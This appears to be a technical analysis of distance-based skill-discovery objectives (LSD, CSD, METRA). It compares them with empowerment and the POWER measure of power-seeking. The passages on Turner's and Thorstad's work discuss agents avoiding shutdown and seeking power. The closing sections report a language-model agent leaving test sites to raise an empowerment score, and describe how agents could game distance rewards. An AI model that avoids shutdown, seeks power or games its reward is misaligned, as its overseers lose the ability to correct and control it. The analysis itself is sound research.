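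### Why a finite maximum is not a stopping point

On the open plane, a point can earn 1 with each step, and the fiftieth step is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting. VIC's formula also has a finite maximum, but its squared term makes the reward fall with further travel beyond a certain latent distance.

The learning algorithm can slightly weaken the push to travel. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for random action, so the policy may give up some speed to keep its actions varied. How much it gives up depends on the scale of the reward. In their robot-arm experiments with CSD, Park and colleagues multiplied the distance reward by 500. This doesn't change which movement covers the most distance, but it makes the bonus smaller relative to the distance reward.

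### If the step limit holds only on average

The ceilings above assume that METRA limits the length of every step. Zheng and colleagues argue that it limits only the average squared length over stored transitions. If so, the reward for a single step can exceed ‖z‖.

Suppose a fraction p of the stored transitions have latent length ℓ and the rest have length 0. The average squared length is then pℓ², and keeping it at or below 1 allows ℓ to be as large as 1/√p. If p is 1 percent, ℓ can reach 10. A policy that suddenly made only those steps could earn a reward of 500 in 50 steps, or about 395 discounted, ten times the previous ceilings.

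The old ceiling still applies to the average over the stored data, because an average length can't exceed the square root of the average squared length. As the new behaviour fills the buffer, φ has to shrink those steps to satisfy the limit. This can take a while, because the Ant's buffer in the METRA experiments holds a million transitions, or 625 rounds of eight episodes.

METRA's published penalty should be stricter than this. Each short step can offset at most ε = 0.001 of the excess from longer steps, so once λ stops changing, the average amount by which squared lengths exceed 1 can be at most 0.001. Steps of length 10 could then make up at most about one in 99,000 stored transitions. Zheng and colleagues measured a spread of step lengths that suggests training doesn't enforce the limit this tightly, so the practical ceiling probably lies between the two cases.

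### LSD: top speed and units

LSD's limit on a step is the straight-line change in the state, after dividing each variable by its typical spread. If v is the largest change the robot can make in one step, measured this way, the ceilings are v‖z‖ per step, Tv‖z‖ per episode and v‖z‖/(1 − γ) with discounting. These ceilings also follow from the published constraint. LSD originally drew its codes from a normal distribution, so ‖z‖ has no upper limit, but a longer code gives the robot no extra reason to go further.

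Suppose a robot moves 0.1 metres per step, and its position under a random policy has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. One step is then 0.2 standard deviations. The table compares LSD with METRA for this robot and one twice as fast, using T = 50, γ = 0.99 and a code of length 1. It covers only position and again gives undiscounted totals first.

| Speed | LSD, open floor | LSD, wall 2 m away | METRA, open floor | METRA, wall 2 m away |
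|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m per step | 10 / 7.9 | 4 / 3.6 | 50 / 39.5 | 20 / 18.2 |
| 0.2 m per step | 20 / 15.8 | 4 / 3.8 | 50 / 39.5 | 10 / 9.6 |

On an open floor, doubling the robot's top speed doubles LSD's maximum but leaves METRA's unchanged, because METRA counts steps. METRA's ceiling of 50 could therefore mean five metres or ten, depending on the top speed. LSD's totals depend on how far the random policy spread the robot's position. If that spread had been only 0.25 metres, all of them would double without the robot going any further.

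The two rows can also describe one robot that gets faster during training. Under METRA, a two-metre walk is worth 20 at first but 10 once the robot has learned to cover that distance in half the time. METRA's target therefore changes during training, but it should stop changing when the robot finds the fastest routes. LSD's measure of distance stays fixed because the researchers calculate the spreads before training.

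How training enforces the constraint can also change LSD's ceiling. Atanassov and colleagues warn that if the straight-line limit applies only to single steps, back-and-forth joint movements can loosen it. Suppose each step moves the body by 0.3 and the legs by 0.4. The total change is 0.5, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², and φ can assign all of it to the body's position. After 50 steps, the latent distance could be 25 although the body has moved only 15. The original LSD avoids this because spectral normalization limits φ for every pair of states.

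### CSD: when a rare move becomes valuable

Under CSD, the maximum total reward depends on how often the agent makes a given move. When an object's position has a variance of 0.01, a one-unit push counts as 100. With a code of length 1, fifty such pushes can earn up to 5,000, or about 3,950 with γ = 0.99. If a wall stops the object after 20 pushes, the maximum falls to 2,000, or about 1,821 with the same discounting. Once the variance rises to 1, the totals match METRA's in the plane-and-wall example.

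These figures hold the model fixed, but CSD keeps refitting it. Suppose that, from a given state, the object moves one unit in a fraction p of the recorded steps and otherwise stays still. The best-fitting normal distribution has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the distance for a push is

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p.

A push counts as 1 if it happens in half of all steps, 99 if it happens in one step in a hundred and 999 if it happens in one step in a thousand. The value has no upper limit as p, the fraction of steps with a push, approaches zero. But an agent that never pushes the object never collects the reward.

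The average distance over all recorded steps, however, is exactly 1 for any p between 0 and 1, counting the steps in which the object stays still. An agent that starts making a rare move often can earn an unusually high reward, but only until the model learns the move's new frequency.

CSD also rescales the variances by their geometric mean, which reduces the effect but doesn't cap it. With ten state variables, nine of which have a variance of 1, the one-in-a-thousand push falls from 999 to about 500. The CSD paper doesn't describe a minimum variance or a cap on the reward, though code often includes safeguards like these. The minimum in CSD's penalty affects only the training of φ, so it doesn't cap the policy's reward.

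Other parts of the training may limit extreme values. In the robot-arm experiments, the policy didn't start learning until round 4,000, when the model had stabilized. The Fetch runs lasted 40,000 rounds and the Kitchen runs 20,000. The agent also acted at random 30 percent of the time, which probably produced enough accidental contact to keep the object's variance from shrinking to nearly zero. Discounting was also stronger. With γ = 0.98, an endless series of equally valuable pushes is worth at most 50 times a single push.

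### Length matching

With length matching, a certain speed is enough, because moving faster than the code specifies lowers the reward. The rule applies to every step, so a point that alternates between standing still and moving at twice the specified speed ends up in the right place but misses the target speed at every step.

This level is a speed, not a stopping point. Atanassov and colleagues note that if the code stays constant, their robot crosses its goal and keeps going in the same direction. It stops at a goal only because the program recalculates the code at every step, making it shorter as the robot approaches.

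The table applies the three meanings to each method, assuming a finite top speed and either a finite episode or discounting.

| Method | Finite maximum? | Sufficient level? | Moving target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | Yes, depending on top speed, walls and units | No | No, the distance measure is fixed before training |
| CSD | Yes for a fixed model, but no fixed ceiling across training | No, though a move loses value as it becomes common | Yes, and an old move can regain its value if the agent stops making it |
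| METRA | Yes, at most T‖z‖, or ‖z‖/(1 − γ) with discounting, if the limit holds for every step | No | Yes, until the agent has found the fastest routes |
| Length matching | Yes, 1 per step | Yes, the speed given by the code | The latent target is fixed, but φ can change how many metres it represents |

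## Far states and controllable states: comparison with empowerment and power-seeking

Whether rewarding distance amounts to rewarding power depends on what power means, and researchers have defined it mathematically in at least two ways. *Empowerment* measures how many different outcomes an agent could bring about from its current state. *POWER* measures how well the agent could do from that state across many possible goals. An agent that maximizes distance doesn't necessarily maximize either, because it can travel a long way and end up somewhere it can do very little.

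### What an agent could do from where it stands

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because owning one gives them an extra option. Empowerment puts a number on such options. For a state s and n steps ahead, it is

𝔈_n(s) = max I(A_1, …, A_n; S_n | s),

where A_1 to A_n are the agent's next n actions and S_n is what its sensors register afterwards. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions. Empowerment therefore describes what the agent could do from s, whatever it actually does. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive.

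When every sequence of actions has one definite outcome, the formula becomes simpler. Knowing the actions then leaves no uncertainty about S_n, so the mutual information equals the entropy of S_n. That entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives

𝔈_n(s) = log(number of different states the agent can reach in n steps).

Suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. On an open floor it can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log 61, or about 4.1. In a corner it can reach only 21, and its empowerment falls to about 3.0. On an endless floor, empowerment is about 4.1 at every square, so travelling doesn't increase it, although METRA would reward every step.

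Salge and colleagues describe an empowerment-driven agent as one that calculates the empowerment of the states around it and moves towards the highest. The skill-learning methods instead train an agent to exercise control from its starting state. VIC, for example, uses the information between codes and final states to estimate empowerment at the starting state. Training gives the agent more distinguishable things to do from there, but doesn't reward it for finishing in a state with more options. LSD, CSD and METRA also reward the agent for where it goes, not for what it could do next. CSD uses "controllability" in a different sense, to mean how rarely the agent makes a change.

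### Movement that nobody commanded

The distance objectives do have one feature in common with measures of control, which is that they ignore movement unrelated to the skill code. Write Δφ for the latent displacement over an episode. If Δφ is independent of z, and the codes average to zero, then

E[Δφᵀz] = E[Δφ]ᵀE[z] = 0.

Suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot 10 m east whatever the robot does. Let φ be the robot's position in metres, and let the code be +1 for east or −1 for west, with equal probability. If the robot only rides the belt, its reward is 10 or −10, which averages zero. If it also walks 3 m in the direction of its code, it ends up 13 m or 7 m east. The rewards are then 13 and −7, which average 3, the distance it walked in the coded direction. In general, when the codes average to zero, the expected reward is the sum of the covariances between each coordinate of the displacement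 and the matching coordinate of the code.

The robot can earn reward from motion it doesn't supply. Suppose it can step onto the belt when the code is +1 and stand beside it when the code is −1. It then earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The belt moves the robot, but the code determines whether the robot is on it.

Covariance also differs from control because it depends on the size of a movement as well as its reliability. Suppose two robots have the same two codes, and one always moves 3 m in the commanded direction. The other moves 20 m, but in the commanded direction only 60 percent of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. With φ fixed in this way, the less reliable robot has the higher average distance reward, 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 compared with 3. An observer who sees where the robots end up learns log 2, or about 0.69 nats, about the reliable robot's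 code but only 0.02 nats about the other's.

### A corridor and a room

The two aims can also conflict when every action works perfectly. Suppose an agent starts at a junction. A one-way corridor runs east for 30 steps to a dead end. Another one-way passage runs west for three steps to a room with ten exits. Each exit leads in one step to its own closet, where the agent must stay. The agent can't wait or turn back anywhere.

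Let φ give every step a length of 1, with the corridor in the positive direction and the room in the negative direction. The codes are again +1 and −1, and episodes last at least 30 steps.

| | Dead end | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward on arrival | 30 | 3 |
| Largest reward available in that direction | 30 | 4, through any exit |
| States the agent can reach on its next step | 1 | 10 |
| Empowerment one step ahead | log 1 = 0 | log 10, about 2.3 |

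The distance reward favours the corridor over the room, and empowerment does the reverse. Empowerment is zero after the first step into the corridor because the agent has no choices left, but METRA would still reward the agent for the remaining 29 steps.

A trained agent would use both directions, since it has a code for each. Its average reward would be (30 + 4)/2 = 17, of which the corridor contributes 15. But all ten exits give the same reward under the code −1, so the agent can use the same one every time and gains no extra reward by learning the other nine.

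The result depends on how many steps each measure covers. In four-step episodes, the agent earns a reward of 4 in either direction. Over four steps, the junction has an empowerment of log 11, or about 2.4, slightly more than the room's, because the agent there can still choose any closet or the corridor.

The two measures can also agree for different reasons. If one exit opened onto a hallway 40 steps long, the distance reward would also lead the agent to the room rather than the corridor, but only because of that hallway, since the other nine exits would still add nothing to the reward.

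### Power-seeking as an aim in itself

Researchers who worry about power-seeking usually describe it as a means to an end, since more resources help an agent achieve its goals. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that it can also arise from an agent's built-in drive to explore. If so, an agent that learns skills without a task might seek power before anyone gives it a goal.

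Hayashi and Takahashi's argument concerns AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI approximates it by predicting the agent's own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between Self-AIXI's current mixture of policies and the optimal policy. They show that a variational estimate of empowerment equals a mutual information minus this gap. As the agent learns, the gap closes and the estimate rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximizes empowerment as well as reward.

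The paper gives the example of an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one offering many actions and the other few. An agent that considered only the reward might be indifferent, but an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the region with more actions.

The derivation supports less than this example suggests. Closing the gap makes the estimate equal to the mutual information the optimal policy already produces, which doesn't by itself show that the agent moves to states where its empowerment is higher. The paper has no experiments, and its assumptions include unlimited computing power and an environment already among the agent's hypotheses.

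Even if the argument holds for empowerment, it doesn't apply to rewards for distance. LSD, CSD and METRA give the same reward for both regions if the latent displacement along z is the same, however many actions are available in each. In the corridor example, METRA gives more reward for the region with fewer options.

### Power as a means to other goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study power as a means to an end. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, where a reward function R assigns a number to each state. V*_R(s) is the most discounted reward an agent can collect from s under R. Their measure averages this over a distribution of reward functions:

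POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The dead end then has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw. In the room, the agent can choose the best of ten closets, so the room's POWER is the average of the highest of ten draws, which is 10/11, or about 0.91. The room therefore has higher POWER than the dead end, just as it has higher empowerment.

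Measures of empowerment and power-seeking don't always give the same result. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrarily chosen number of steps and can miss how a choice now affects choices later. In their example, two states have equal empowerment for any number of steps, although the agent has more control over its path when it starts from one of them.

Their main theorems are about which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over all the ways of reassigning a given reward function's values among the states. Suppose one action opens up a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options. Then, under certain conditions on the layout of the world, the first action is optimal for at least as many reassignments as the second. In the corridor example, only the final state matters to an agent that maximizes its long-run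 average reward. Ten of the eleven final states are closets, so if their rewards all differ, the best one is a closet in ten out of every eleven reassignments. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown if it is a single final state and staying active leaves several others open.

The theorems cover METRA's reward fairly directly. With discounting, as in the example of the point and the wall, the total reward is a weighted average of the agent's latent positions along z, measured from its starting point. If φ and z are fixed and the episode never ends, this is equivalent to giving each state the reward φ(s)ᵀz, the kind of reward function Turner and colleagues study.

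However, it is only one of the many reassignments counted in the theorems. In the corridor example, the code +1 gives the dead end the highest value, so it belongs to the one in eleven that favours the corridor. Most of the other reassignments couldn't come from a distance reward, because φ has to place neighbouring states close together and shuffling the values would break this rule. A result that holds for most reassignments is therefore weak evidence about distance rewards. Turner and colleagues make a related point, noting that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

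Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this difference by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions make entering it at least as good as staying active. Thorstad argues that if a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, counting them is a poor guide to what it would do.

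A Dreamland with a million states has a one-step empowerment of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. But METRA's limit lets φ place any two of its states at most 1 apart, so an agent there could gain almost no reward by moving around. The distance reward depends on how far apart states are, not how many there are.

Part of the concern holds without the theorems. An agent rewarded for distance has an incentive to secure anything that helps it go further. If someone switches off a robot after 20 steps of a 50-step episode on an open floor, it loses up to 30 in reward. A charged battery or an open door could be valuable for the same reason. If the robot has already reached a wall and can't get any further, it loses no reward by being switched off. The incentive therefore applies only to control that leads to more distance.

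Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful for a goal, an agent pursuing power, and an agent pursuing enough power to disempower humanity. A distance reward can make some kinds of control useful, but none of the robot experiments with LSD, CSD or METRA described above tests whether an agent would resist being switched off. The closest case is probably an episode that ends when the robot falls, which gives the robot a reason to keep its balance.

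A different training set-up could make rewarding distance more like rewarding power. Suppose z changed without warning during an episode, and the agent's expected reward included what it would earn under the new code. An agent at the dead end could earn nothing after the change, whereas one in a central hall could set off in any direction. The agent would have a reason to stay where it could travel far under many codes. In effect, it would be seeking POWER, with the skill codes as the possible goals. In METRA's standard training, z stays fixed for the whole episode, so the agent doesn't have this reason.

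### What control-maximization theory proves

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, ask why skills learned from mutual information should help an agent reach goals. They first separate three versions of goal-reaching, in which the agent must be at the goal at an exact time, reach it before a deadline, or return to it as often as possible. These versions can require different behaviour. For example, the version determines whether an agent crossing a river should jump, which is quick but usually fails, or take the slower, safer bridge.

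The versions share *goal sensitivity*, which is how much better an agent does at reaching a goal when given that goal than when given a random one. The corridor world has 44 states: the junction, 30 corridor states, three states leading to and including the room, and ten closets. Suppose an agent in the room has to reach a randomly chosen state in exactly one step. It succeeds for 10 of the 44 goals if it uses the exits as well as possible, and for 1 in 44 on average if it ignores its goal. Its goal sensitivity is the difference, 9/44. At the dead end, the goal makes no difference, so the sensitivity is zero.

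For exact timing and repeated visits, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that average success equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, where N is the number of states, so maximizing one maximizes the other. For deadlines, goal sensitivity gives only a lower bound on success. They also show that in a world without chance, n-step empowerment equals log(1 + N𝒞*), where 𝒞* is the highest possible goal sensitivity for reaching a goal in exactly n steps. In the room this gives log(1 + 44 × 9/44) = log 10, as before.

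Their next result links goal sensitivity to mutual information. For exact timing and repeated visits, they prove upper and lower bounds on the information that the agent's behaviour carries about its goal. With the best use of the room's exits, the lower bound is about 0.34 and the upper bound is log 10, or about 2.3. For deadlines, they prove only a lower bound in general.

These results apply to skills under the assumption that a separate rule chooses a skill for each goal. The information about goals then stays close to the information that skill training maximized, as long as the rule uses the skills about equally often. If it nearly always chooses the same few, the other skills contribute little.

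The version of mutual information also has to match the task. Suppose two skills take an agent along different routes around a pond to the same spot. An observer who sees the whole route can tell the skills apart perfectly, but choosing between them doesn't change where the agent ends up.

These theorems support the idea that mutual-information methods train an agent to exercise control, but they don't cover rewards for distance. Modirshanechi and colleagues mention LSD and METRA only as alternatives to the methods they analyse. Their results can't be assumed to hold for distance rewards, because the robot that moved 20 m unreliably earned more distance reward while revealing less about its code. Zheng and colleagues' account of METRA doesn't extend the theorems to distance rewards either, because the policy's reward leaves out part of their mutual-information bound. The theorems also assume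 a finite number of states, and Modirshanechi and colleagues expect the results about skills to be harder to extend to continuous worlds such as the Ant's.

### What the trained policy does when something else picks z

The objective sets the policy's reward only during training. Afterwards, a person, a program or a second network chooses the policy's code. In the corridor example, the code +1 sends the agent to the dead end and −1 sends it to the room. If the task is to reach a closet, the controller will always choose −1, even though the corridor earned far more reward in training.

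This makes the trained policy more like a steerable vehicle than an agent that tries to maximize its total distance. It may still keep going longer than the controller intended, as LSD's point agents did in longer episodes, but how far it goes depends on when the controller changes the code. Training with a fixed z also gives the policy no practice at influencing which code it receives, so it has no obvious way to learn to resist a change.

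Training therefore gives control largely to whoever chooses the code z, here called the controller. If a policy ignores z, the controller can't use z to influence it. If the policy can reliably travel in eight directions, the controller can choose among eight outcomes, which is log 8, or about 2.1 nats, by the measure used for empowerment. These skills would be as useful to a controller with a harmful goal as to one with a harmless goal.

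*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems beyond optimal agents to decision-making procedures that people can redirect by changing a parameter. A skill code is one such parameter. If an agent in the corridor world had eleven codes and each led to a different final state, ten would send it through the room. An agent given random codes would therefore usually pass through the room, the state with the most options, even if its policy had no preference for options.

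Training can also produce behaviour that differs from what the objective rewards. Thorstad describes an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A skill policy could similarly learn to follow something that correlated with distance in training, such as a change in floor colour. METRA's Quadruped showed such a gap in the GenDa team's tests, where it mostly failed from random starting points, although METRA's objective would reward travel from any of them.

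For this reason, theorems about optimal behaviour need an extra step before they apply to trained agents. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) supplies one by assuming that the agent learns a goal consistent with its training. The paper argues that, under this assumption, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since cautioned against this kind of inference, arguing that trained policies don't optimize reward. It is also unclear what goal a skill policy would learn. "Go far in direction z" is one candidate, but it changes whenever the controller changes z.

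### Language-model agents

A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no language-model agent trained with LSD, CSD or METRA. The search didn't cover mutual-information skill learning in language models.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of skills in language-model agents, reports that fully autonomous skill discovery is still rare and describes adapting unsupervised skill discovery from reinforcement learning as "one possible path" for future research. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a language model without correct answers by rewarding its confidence in its own output. This pushes the model towards less varied answers, whereas skill discovery aims for more varied behaviour.

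Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured a form of empowerment in existing models but didn't train models to increase it. They estimated how much information each action carried about later states, using the actions the agent took. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a website and log in. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored about 0.15 bits on average, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one. The true value can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from estimation error.

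Song and colleagues' results also show that reaching many states isn't the same as having control. In a customer-service test, task performance correlated negatively (−0.71) with how widely the agents ranged over different states, but positively (0.71) with their estimated empowerment. Higher empowerment estimates didn't always mean better performance, though. On one set of tasks, one model left the test website for real ones in 40 percent of its attempts, which raised its empowerment score while it failed the tasks. Song and colleagues warn that training agents to maximize empowerment could encourage them to game the measure or explore unsafely.

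Applying METRA to text would require a useful definition of distance. If the state were the full transcript of a conversation, any new word would move the model one step further from the start. The model could begin with a different word for each code and then write anything. φ could give each opening word its own direction and map longer transcripts further along it, so the model, much like the posing Ants, would earn the maximum reward without doing anything useful.
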